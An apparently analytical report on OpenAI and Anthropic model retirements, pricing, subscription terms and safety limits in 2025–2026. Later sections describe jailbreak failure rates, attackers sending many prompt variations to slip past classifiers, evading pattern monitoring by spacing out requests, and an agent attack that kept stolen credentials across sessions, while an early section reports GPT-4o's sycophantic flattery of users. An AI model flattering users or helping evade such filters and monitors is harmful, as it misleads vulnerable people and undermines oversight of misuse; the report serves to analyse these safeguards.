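OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, and moved existing conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant or the GPT-5.4 models. It gave 30 days' notice of GPT-4.5's retirement and 90 days' notice of o3's. The company explained in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) that retiring little-used models helped it serve its newest ones better. When it replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default in May, it let subscribers keep using the old model for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default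 ChatGPT more personal*.

In each of these cases, OpenAI moved subscribers away from older models. If older models had been a cheap way to serve people who liked them, OpenAI would have had a reason to move subscribers to them instead, at least those who asked.

### Older models as a safety problem

GPT-4o's warmth was hard to separate from its faults. On 29 April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a four-day-old update to the model because the updated version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A sycophantic chatbot can encourage a bad decision or reinforce a delusion, and a lonely user may come to depend on it. The version that stayed in ChatGPT still had a reputation for pleasing people, which was part of its appeal for some subscribers.

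In the break-even condition, a subscriber who stays because of an unhealthy attachment counts the same as one who stays because the model is useful. A company that judged an older model only by cancellations could keep it because of unhealthy attachments. Some attached users came to no harm and preferred the older model's style for writing or conversation. OpenAI can't easily use subscription records to tell the two groups apart.

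One compromise is to keep the older model but send risky conversations to a newer one. In September 2025 OpenAI was using its router to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards in such conversations by 65% to 80%. From then on, it sent these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, even when the user had selected another non-reasoning model, which would include GPT-4o. This works only when the system detects the distress, and it may miss dependence that builds up over months of conversations that each look harmless.

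Two months before the December rollback, OpenAI had moved sensitive conversations in ChatGPT to its fast model. The rollback therefore changed less than The Decoder and Gizmodo suggested. Both reported that free users would lose a safeguard because ChatGPT would no longer pass sensitive questions to a reasoning model. The remaining question was whether the new fast model handled those questions well enough.

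OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains the company's own test results. A score of 1 means that no response broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.883 | 0.995 | 0.915 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.955 |
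| Self-harm | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.963 |
| Harassment | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.859 |
| Hate | 0.897 | 0.802 | 0.923 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.976 | 0.878 | 0.975 |

OpenAI says its mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and its emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 Instant failed the mental health test in 0.5% of cases, compared with 11.7% for the previous fast model, and did better than the new reasoning model. This result supports OpenAI's decision, although the reasoning model did slightly better on emotional reliance and self-harm.

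The failure rate on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, rose from 2.4% to 12.2%. OpenAI attributed some of the increase to mistakes by its automatic grader and the rest to a real decline in performance on requests for help with illicit activities. The results for hate and harassment also got worse.

Free users may have lost more in the quality of ordinary advice. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.48 and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.63. To use Thinking for a complicated question about symptoms, free users now had to know it existed and select it.

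OpenAI didn't include GPT-4o in these comparisons, so they don't show how much safer GPT-4o's users became when they switched models. A new default can also be less safe in some respects. OpenAI found small declines in GPT-5.3 Instant's handling of graphic violence and violent crime, though they had low statistical significance. GPT-6 did worse than its predecessor on some tests involving teenagers, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026).

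These results give a developer reasons both for and against delaying a new model, since a delay avoids any new weaknesses but leaves users with the faults of the old one. The developer can fix some of those faults without a new release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 Instant in October 2025, if it is willing to spend staff time on a model it is about to replace.

### The default models of late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) described the fast model as ChatGPT's most-used model. In May, OpenAI gave its successor, GPT-5.5 Instant, to both free and paying users. In August, OpenAI again gave users different models depending on their plan. Plus and Pro subscribers got an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, and free and Go users got Luna, the smallest.

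A week earlier, OpenAI had cut Luna's API price by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Before the cut, Luna cost 80% less than Sol, according to OpenAI's *How GPT-5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). Sol's price didn't change, so Luna's price fell to about 4% of Sol's. If prices reflected costs, k for this move would be 0.04. The lowest k for an older model in Anthropic's price lists was 0.5.

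A message with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 0.08 cents at Luna's new price and 2 cents at Sol's. In 2025 OpenAI spent about 40 cents a month on each free user, which would buy 500 such messages from Luna or 20 from Sol. This helps explain how OpenAI could afford to remove the limit on text messages for free users.

The price probably fell further than the cost. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to greater efficiency, which GPT-5.6 helped achieve, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also cites competition from cheap Chinese open-weight models. Even if Luna's running cost relative to Sol's were five times what their prices suggest, k would be only 0.2.

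Free users also got better answers on at least one measure. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an internal test with financial, medical and legal questions. Responses with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. Luna, the small model, thus achieved most of Sol's improvement at a much lower price. OpenAI chose the test, and the gap between Luna and Sol may well be wider for harder work. The Decoder emphasised that free users were getting more chats from a weaker model, and doubted that extra controls would help people who had largely ignored the old model menu.

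On 7 October, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users GPT-6 Sol and said that free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna from the next day, as Moon reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI's help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the free default. Either the company hadn't updated the page or the change was taking longer than planned. If the change was late, free users were a generation behind subscribers for a few weeks, the closest OpenAI came in 2026 to using an older model as a cheaper default.

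Subscribers who had set their menu to "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. OpenAI said the launch wouldn't retire any of the older models in the menu, whereas the GPT-5 launch in August 2025 had removed older models.

OpenAI has begun to use smaller models for some paying customers too. On 26 October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-range model, in Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks. The default for some Plus and Pro subscribers changed from GPT-6.1 Sol with light reasoning to Terra with medium reasoning. Terra may cost less per token but use more tokens, so the saving on each task is uncertain. Terra was also about a month newer than Sol.

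Three days later, OpenAI doubled the allowance for Work and its coding tool, Codex, on the $100 plan, and cancelled a cut to the $200 plan that it had announced a month earlier. Both changes helped subscribers with heavy workloads.

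## Claude Fable 5 and the cheaper subscriptions

When OpenAI changed its default models, it mostly moved people to the next generation. Anthropic came closer to moving subscribers to an older model in June 2026, when it gave them Claude Fable 5 and announced that it would remove the model two weeks later. Subscribers would then have to pay for Fable by the token or go back to the previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8, which had half Fable's list price. By the end of July, Anthropic had carried out this plan for the $20 subscription and abandoned it for the $100 and $200 ones.

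### Six weeks of changing terms

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Customers who paid by usage had full access from the first day. Subscribers on every paid plan could use the model at no extra cost through 22 June. After that they would need usage credits, which pay for use by the token on top of the monthly fee. Anthropic expected demand to be very high and hard to predict, and said it would rather give subscribers brief early access than make them wait. It would extend the free period if it had the capacity, and it aimed to make Fable a standard part of subscriptions later.

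The free period lasted three days. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

| Date (2026) | Terms for paying subscribers |
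|---|---|
| 9 June | All paid plans include Fable 5, with credits to follow from 23 June |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model for all users |
| 1 July | Fable returns for up to half of the weekly usage limit, until 7 July |
| 7 July | Anthropic extends this to 12 July |
| 12 July | Anthropic extends it again, to 19 July |
| 20 July | Max and Team Premium keep Fable for up to half of the weekly limit; Pro and Team Standard pay with credits |

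Pro is the $20 plan, and Max cost $100 or $200 at the time, depending on the usage limit. Team plans are for small organisations and have standard and premium seats.

The original deadline passed while nobody had the model, so the first real test came in July. On the morning of 7 July, Mehta pointed out in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) that the government had forced the first withdrawal but Anthropic had chosen the second. After a backlash, Anthropic postponed the second withdrawal that night, hours before the deadline, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026). In the end, Pro subscribers had Fable for about 22 days, eight more than Anthropic had first planned, although from July they could use only half of their allowance on it.

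To soften the change, Anthropic gave each Pro subscriber a one-time credit of $100. Team plans got the same amount for each standard seat, up to $2,500 per organisation. The credit worked with any Claude model and expired on 17 September, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*.

Max subscribers kept a temporary 50% increase in their usage limits for longer than some early reports suggested. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* shows that the company extended the increase, which applied only to Claude Code, to 31 August. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* had reported that it would end on 20 July, reducing regular limits by 33%.

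### What a heavy Fable user costs

Suppose a programmer runs ten coding sessions a day, 20 days a month, each the same size as the one used earlier to compare Fable 5 with Fable 5.2. That comes to 400 million stored input tokens, 20 million new input tokens and 10 million output tokens a month. The table gives the monthly bill at list prices, excluding the charge for storing text and assuming that Opus 4.8 cost half as much as Fable 5 for every kind of token. Stored input cost $1 per million tokens on Fable 5 and $0.25 on Fable 5.1, its successor from the end of August, according to iGeeksBlog's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs*.

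| Model | Stored input | New input | Output | Total at list price | Estimated cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $400 | $200 | $500 | $1,100 | $160 |
| Fable 5.1 | $100 | $200 | $500 | $800 | $120 |
| Fable 5.2 | $80 | $160 | $400 | $640 | $95 |
| Opus 4.8 | $200 | $100 | $250 | $550 | $80 |

At list prices, this programmer's Fable 5 tokens would cost 55 times the Pro fee and more than five times the fee for the $200 plan. But list prices include Anthropic's margin, so the last column estimates serving costs by dividing list prices by 6.8, the company's ratio of revenue to serving costs in the first half of 2026. On this estimate, Anthropic would make about $40 a month from the programmer on the $200 plan and lose about $60 on the $100 plan. If API prices are only four times serving costs, as SemiAnalysis assumed, serving these tokens costs $275 a month and Anthropic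 loses money even on the $200 plan.

The ratio is an average over all of Anthropic's models, so the margin on Fable may be higher or lower. List prices also overstate the revenue Anthropic gives up, because few people who use $1,100 worth of tokens under a flat fee would pay $1,100 for them. But if businesses were waiting to buy Fable by the token in July, the real cost of serving a subscriber was much closer to the list price.

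A lighter user might ask ten questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At Fable 5's list price, each question costs 7 cents, which comes to $21 a month. Serving them would cost Anthropic about $3 a month. The $100 credit would have covered 24 such questions a day for 60 days, but would have lasted the programmer less than two days. Once the credit ran out, a Pro subscriber who kept asking Fable ten questions a day would pay twice as much as before.

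### Whether a shortage of chips explains it

Anthropic cited limited capacity at the launch, before anyone had complained, so it didn't invent the explanation later to excuse an unpopular decision. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) reports that Anthropic said again in July that demand had been unexpectedly high. The company's heavy spending on short-notice computing in the third quarter supports the capacity explanation.

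Still, the shortage depended partly on how Anthropic divided its chips. When the company relented, Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, wondered whether it would have to cut back on training to free enough of them. Anthropic had room to do so, because research and other work took about 2.7 times as much computing as serving did. Moving a tenth of that computing to serving would have increased serving capacity by about 27%, if the chips suited the work, but it would also have slowed work on the next model.

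A shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic drew the line between Pro and Max. The plan table that Anthropic published in November gives the $100 plan five times the weekly allowance of the $20 Pro plan and the $200 plan ten times, so all three cost the same per unit of allowance. Those weekly limits hadn't changed when Anthropic renamed the $200 plan Ultra at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). If the same proportions held in July, the $20 plan would have covered as large a share of Fable's cost as the $200 plan, for subscribers who used their whole allowance.

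The allowance already limits how much Fable can cost Anthropic. Fable models use it up faster than other Claude models do, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. If Anthropic counts usage in proportion to cost, someone who reaches the limit every week costs the same with either model and gets about half as much work out of Fable. Taking Fable away from that person would save nothing. The saving would come from people who have a fixed amount of work and never reach the limit, because a cheaper model would do the same work for less. Anthropic doesn't publish how it weights each model's usage, but it also restricts Fable to half of the allowance. This suggests either that it counts Fable use at less than its full cost or that it wants to limit demand for Fable in particular.

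The break-even condition gives a rough idea of how many cancellations Anthropic could accept. Suppose a Pro subscriber costs $3 a month to serve with Opus 4.8, in line with the company's overall margin, and would do half of the work on Fable if the plan included it. That half would cost $3 instead of $1.50, bringing the total to $4.50. Leaving Fable out raises the subscriber's contribution from $15.50 to $17, so Anthropic gains if fewer than about 9% of subscribers leave because of it. If serving costs are $6, because subscribers use a larger share of the computing than their fees suggest, the limit is 21%. The percentages are the same for the $100 and $200 plans if serving costs rise in line with the fee. In that case, cost alone gave Anthropic no reason to treat the plans differently, and it must have expected a difference in how many subscribers would leave or what the rest would buy.

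### Usage credits and upgrades

Another explanation is that Anthropic wanted heavy users to pay by the token. The terms of the $100 credit fit this, because subscribers who claimed it had to switch on usage credits and add a payment method if their account had none. Anthropic didn't charge them unless they later bought more credits, but anyone who had got used to Fable by September was already set up to do so.

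The settlement fits that explanation less well. Anthropic had planned to move everyone to credits, but it let subscribers on the most expensive plans, who tend to be the heaviest users, keep Fable under a flat fee. They pay by the token only for what they use beyond half of their weekly limit. Anthropic has since added monthly API credits to its plan table, worth $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra. These credits equal the plans' fees, so this doesn't look like an attempt to get more money from these customers.

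Upgrades may matter more than credits. A Pro subscriber who moves to the $100 plan to get Fable adds $80 a month to Anthropic's revenue, which offsets four cancellations. If 15 out of 100 Pro subscribers left and 5 upgraded, monthly revenue would rise from $2,000 to $2,100, even though Anthropic had lost 15% of those subscribers. Upgraded subscribers can also use five times as much, so profit would rise by less than revenue and could fall if they used most of that allowance. Anthropic hasn't said how many people upgraded.

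### Competition from GPT-5.6 Sol

For part of the summer, Anthropic's subscribers had no obvious alternative. While the government was keeping Fable off the market, OpenAI had also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported when the controls on Fable ended. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have reached ordinary subscribers around 10 July. On 12 July the head of OpenAI's Codex called the previous 48 hours intense and said the product had 6 million active users.

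The first extension, on 7 July, therefore probably came before most subscribers could switch to Sol. Complaints were enough to win them five more days, though Anthropic may also have known what OpenAI was about to release. Anthropic made its later concessions when subscribers could switch. It extended access again on 12 July. Less than an hour later, OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour usage limit on its paid plans, according to 赵's report for a Chinese financial news site, *Claude Fable 5再度延期，OpenAI Sol取消限制，AI用户争夺战白热化*. Willison (2026) wrote the same day that OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long Fable would stay, and urged Anthropic to keep it in the plans permanently. Within a week Anthropic agreed to do so for the Max plans.

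The Decoder also thought competition was the likely reason, and described Sol as performing similarly to Fable at a third of the cost. But Sol's list prices were about $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, which were half and 60% of Fable 5's. Sol would have cost a third as much per task only if it also used roughly 40% fewer tokens. 赵 reported that Sol equalled or beat Fable on some benchmarks but was still behind in code quality and overall experience. Competition from a slightly worse but much cheaper model was apparently enough to make Anthropic change its plans.

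Willison argued that a $100 or $200 plan is hard to sell if it doesn't include the company's best model. Without Fable, Max would have offered only more use of the same models as Pro. The extra use would still help programmers who keep reaching Pro's limits, and plenty of work doesn't need the strongest model. Even now, Anthropic recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. But in mid-July OpenAI was offering both its best model and looser limits, so Max would have compared badly in both respects.

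The argument is weaker for Pro. Someone who pays $20 is more likely to ask everyday questions, for which Opus was good enough, and would have to care a lot about Fable to move their work elsewhere. Sol was also available for $20, so the Pro subscribers who did care had a reason to leave. Anthropic accepted that risk and has kept to its decision. It gave way on the plans where each cancellation costs it five or ten times as much in fees, and where customers had probably subscribed to use Claude heavily.

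### The missing cancellation figures

赵 reports that many users posted screenshots of large credit bills and cancelled subscriptions in July, and threatened to move to Sol or to Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. The article gives no numbers, and people who post proof of cancelling are not a representative sample. Willison doesn't say how many users OpenAI was winning either. OpenAI's figure of 6 million active users includes existing users, so it doesn't show how many came from Anthropic.

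Anthropic hasn't published cancellations by plan. Its subscription revenue was higher in the third quarter than in all of the first half, which rules out a collapse. But new customers and upgrades could have offset many cancellations, and revenue might have grown faster if Pro had kept Fable.

Anthropic must have much better evidence than this. From 12 to 30 June, every subscriber who had been using Fable went back to an older model. After 20 July, only those on the cheaper plans did. Anthropic could compare cancellations on Pro and Max before and after each date to get a close estimate of how many people leave when a company moves them to an older model. The estimate would be imperfect because many subscribers may have blamed the government for the first interruption, and the $100 credit gave Pro users a reason to stay until September.

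### The terms under Fable 5.2

Anthropic has since released two more Fable models on the same terms. Notebookcheck's *Claude Fable 5.1 is not included in your Pro subscription* noted that Pro, which it called the most popular tier, got no new credit when Fable 5.1 came out. Subscribers whose plans included the model got a more economical version on the web, where it reasoned at medium effort by default, than in Claude Code, where the default was high. The subscription fee and the rule for Pro did not change.

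In December 2026 the terms for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 were as follows.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Fable models |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Not available |
| Pro | $20 | Usage credits only |
| Max | $100 | Up to half of the weekly limit, then credits |
| Ultra | $200 | Up to half of the weekly limit, then credits |

Premium seats on Team plans follow the Max rule and standard seats follow the Pro rule.

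Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November at $8 and $40 per million tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor. For one week, Pro included all the Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*. A free week costs little and shows Pro subscribers what they would get by upgrading. Max and Ultra subscribers received one to three "resets", depending on how long they had been paying. Each reset restores the part of the weekly allowance they have used on Fable. Anyone who cancelled or downgraded lost their unused resets. Anthropic evidently thought keeping these customers was worth some extra computing.

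Including Fable in Pro would cost Anthropic less now than in June. The programmer's monthly work costs 42% less at Fable 5.2's list prices than at Fable 5's, and Anthropic now has far more computing capacity. Yet six months after Anthropic said it aimed to restore Fable to subscriptions, it has done so only for people who pay at least $100 or have a premium seat. Either Anthropic still has too little capacity, or it now finds the difference between the plans useful in itself.

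However, Pro subscribers didn't stay on an old model for long. Anthropic added Opus 5 to their plan in late July, soon after removing Fable 5, and added Opus 5.5 about two months later. In the comparison Anthropic published when it released Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on nearly every test. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult programming, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%. For about seven weeks, until Fable 5.2 came out, the $20 plan therefore included a model that was better at most of these tasks than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic reserved for its more expensive plans.

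## Safety limits on Anthropic's strongest models

Anthropic cited limited capacity when it removed Fable from the cheaper plans. It has also limited its strongest models for safety reasons, and those limits have reduced its sales to businesses, which bring in most of its revenue. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In June it released Fable 5 with filters that pass risky requests to the older Opus 4.8, and it required business customers to let it store their Fable conversations for 30 days. Anthropic still restricts Mythos and still filters Fable, though less strictly than at first. It began making exceptions to the storage rule within three months.

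### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was so good at programming that it could find security flaws on a large scale. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* reports that by the time of the announcement it had found thousands that the software's makers didn't know about. Because attackers could have used the same skill, Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. This was meant to let them repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Everyone else would have to wait until Anthropic had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse.

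Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this, according to LLM Stats, a site that compares models. The partners used up to $100 million in free credits, then paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. At Anthropic's average ratio of revenue to serving costs, those credits would cost it about $15 million in computing.

The revenue Anthropic gave up by restricting Mythos depends on how much computing the model needed. Anthropic earned about $7.7 billion in an average two months of that spring, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Suppose it had sold Mythos to everyone and moved a tenth of its serving chips from Opus to the new model. If Mythos needed five times as much computing per token as Opus, those chips would have earned the same revenue as before, because Mythos was also priced five times as high.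 Anthropic would then have lost no revenue in the short run by restricting it. If Mythos needed only three times as much computing, each of those chips would have earned 67% more, and Anthropic gave up about $500 million. This estimate assumes enough customers would have paid the price, and it leaves out longer-term revenue from customers who would have come for Mythos and stayed.

Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI told investors Anthropic was holding Mythos back because it lacked computing. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic did struggle to serve Fable 5 to its subscribers two months later, at a price 60% below that of Mythos in April. The price cut leaves unclear how much money Anthropic gave up by not releasing Mythos generally in April. If Anthropic had since found a much cheaper way to run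 a model of this class, the release would have earned little. If the April price included a large margin, it would have earned a good deal.

Anthropic probably held Mythos back for safety reasons. A shortage of chips doesn't explain why it chose customers by the kind of work they do, because it could have let the high price limit demand, or capped each customer's use, as it later did with Fable. It also released Fable while chips were still scarce. The shortage did mean that holding Mythos back cost Anthropic little money. A company paying for idle chips under take-or-pay contracts would have found it much harder to hold back a model.

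In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) pointed out that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. The timing fits two explanations. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released the model then because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Analysts at the research firm Forrester wrote in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that a company about to list its shares was never going to hold back its best model indefinitely.

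Anthropic still sells Mythos only to vetted customers, but it no longer charges a premium. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current version at $8 and $40, the same as Fable 5.2. The restriction now loses Anthropic mainly the revenue from other customers' requests that Fable's filters block.

### Handing risky requests to Opus 4.8

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier detects such a request, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic uses the older model here because it is weaker, not to save money. Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general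 use*.

Anthropic saves very little money by falling back to Opus. It reported at the launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. Even if Opus handled every request in those sessions at half Fable's cost, the serving bill would fall by at most 2.5%. The classifiers also use computing power, including on harmless requests, and Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't include a figure for that cost.

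The filters let Anthropic start selling Fable sooner. The company wrote that it had made them broad in order to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Waiting for more precise filters would have cost Anthropic all of Fable's revenue until they were ready, while broad ones put revenue from at most one session in twenty at risk. That figure is an average, and some users were affected much more often. Fable initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who paid Fable's price often got the other model's answers.

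Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much the filters reduce Fable 5.1's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter filters, scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Opus 5 scored 52.3% at half the list price. If the filters account for the whole difference between Mythos and Fable, they removed more than half of the model's lead over Opus 5. The filters would reduce performance less on work that rarely involves security or biology.

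Anthropic hasn't said what share of the diverted requests were harmless, but it reported that by September its biology filters stopped harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than at launch. It also said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that let Fable look for security flaws, though not write code to exploit them. Fable still passes life sciences research and development to Opus, along with several kinds of security work that could also help an attacker.

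In the tests of Fable 5.1, Opus 5 handled the biology tasks that the filters blocked, but Opus 4.8 still handled the blocked cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic therefore has a reason to keep an older model running even after a better one is available at the same price.

Some of the filters also protect Anthropic from competitors. A rival that distilled Fable could sell similar abilities without paying to develop them. Anthropic had also planned to secretly make Fable less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, which it estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. After objections, it switched to openly sending those requests to Opus 4.8. The Stratechery newsletter's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* interprets the original plan as a sign that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build such models. Anthropic's stated reason was that helping other developers could speed up AI progress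 without adequate safeguards. Such a filter serves both the commercial and the safety purpose, so its existence is little evidence of which mattered more.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

Many businesses use AI models under zero data retention, an agreement that the developer won't store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic ended this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It would keep all conversations with these models for 30 days, and businesses with these agreements couldn't opt out, according to Forrester. Consumer subscribers saw no change, since Anthropic already stored their conversations.

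The reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the filters. If a filter misses one variation in a hundred, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. But Anthropic could notice this without storing conversations, because it already kept its classifiers' results under its older zero-retention terms, and almost 300 blocked requests from one customer would stand out.

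Stored text matters more when each request looks harmless on its own. An OpenAI executive gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Stolen passwords and access keys cause a similar problem, because the thief's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data. Its staff couldn't read conversations by default. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*.

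Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable within a day of the launch while its lawyers studied the data retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. It kept selling the model to its own customers, as Free Press Journal noted. Banks, hospitals and law firms also objected. European privacy law lets a supplier hold their data for a limited time under a suitable contract, so Willing (2026) overstates the conflict in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* by writing that storing it violates the law. Contracts were still a large part of the problem, because a bank that let Anthropic store its data would have to notify its customers, rewrite agreements and satisfy its own rules about who may see confidential material.

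These businesses could still use Anthropic's other models with zero retention, including Opus 5 from late July. The rule therefore left them on a cheaper model, much like the Pro subscribers who lost Fable. Anthropic hasn't published how much revenue it lost as a result. If these businesses supplied a tenth of its third-quarter revenue and would have spent 20% more with Fable, the loss was about $340 million that quarter.

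In a risk report on 14 August, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but called it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quoted the passage on 19 August, the day OpenAI announced a competing system.

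OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, automatically looks for patterns across a customer's conversations. The conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem but can't read the conversation, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It can then decide whether to act against the account. The company was still testing the system with early customers, but it had shown regulated businesses a way to use its best models without handing over their data.

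### What Anthropic changed in September

On 1 September, thirteen days after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep their conversations in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while automated systems look for signs of serious misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the systems alert the customer when they find something, and the customer's staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees don't need to read anything.

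Anthropic opened a public beta of the monitoring system in late November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that each alert is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers, and that a company can feed it into its existing security software. On Amazon's and Google's own AI services, the cloud provider runs the monitoring. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for the storage.

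| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | Checks for patterns in stored text | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | Nobody | No | Nobody |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or a cloud provider | Yes | Approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Yes | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | Yes | The customer's staff |

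Anthropic kept the automated search for patterns, its main argument in June for storing data, but gave up the right to have its own employees check what the search finds. This may be an improvement when passwords are stolen, since the customer knows its own staff and wants to catch the thief. It works badly if the customer is misusing the model, or if the culprit is on the team that receives the alerts. Anthropic says it can still respond to misuse, but it has explained less clearly than OpenAI what it learns when the system raises an alert.

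Anthropic also lost data it could have used to improve its filters. In June it said the stored conversations would help it identify harmless requests that the filters had stopped. Under the new system, neither Anthropic nor the cloud providers can use the conversations to train classifiers. Customers who want fewer harmless requests diverted may therefore have slowed Anthropic's efforts to fix the problem.

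The period the monitoring covers is unclear. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* reported that customers would still have to keep conversations for 30 days, while The Stack reported that they could follow their own retention policies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that Anthropic hadn't said how far back its systems look. If the period is short, an attacker could evade detection by spacing requests out.

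In its largest concession, which was meant to be temporary, Anthropic let eligible businesses use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention from 1 September until the new system was ready. It later added Fable 5.2. Anthropic's filters still checked each request as it arrived, but there was no stored text to search for patterns. Anthropic made this exception less than three weeks after calling such monitoring essential. In late November it was still offering the exception for customers' internal business applications, and certain products built on Claude could extend it to their own eligible business customers, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

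The danger during those twelve weeks was real. Pogorelec recounts that in September Anthropic described an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The exempt businesses were presumably not planning attacks, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption after misuse. But exempting well-known companies does nothing about the theft of business customers' credentials, which Anthropic had itself cited as a reason to store data.

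### Whether customers wore down a safeguard

Willing called the September change a reversal, and the exemption supports that description. Anthropic considered the rule essential, but after customers complained and a competitor offered them something better, it exempted some of them before the rule's replacement existed. If Anthropic had put safety first, it could have left those customers on Opus 5 for another three months.

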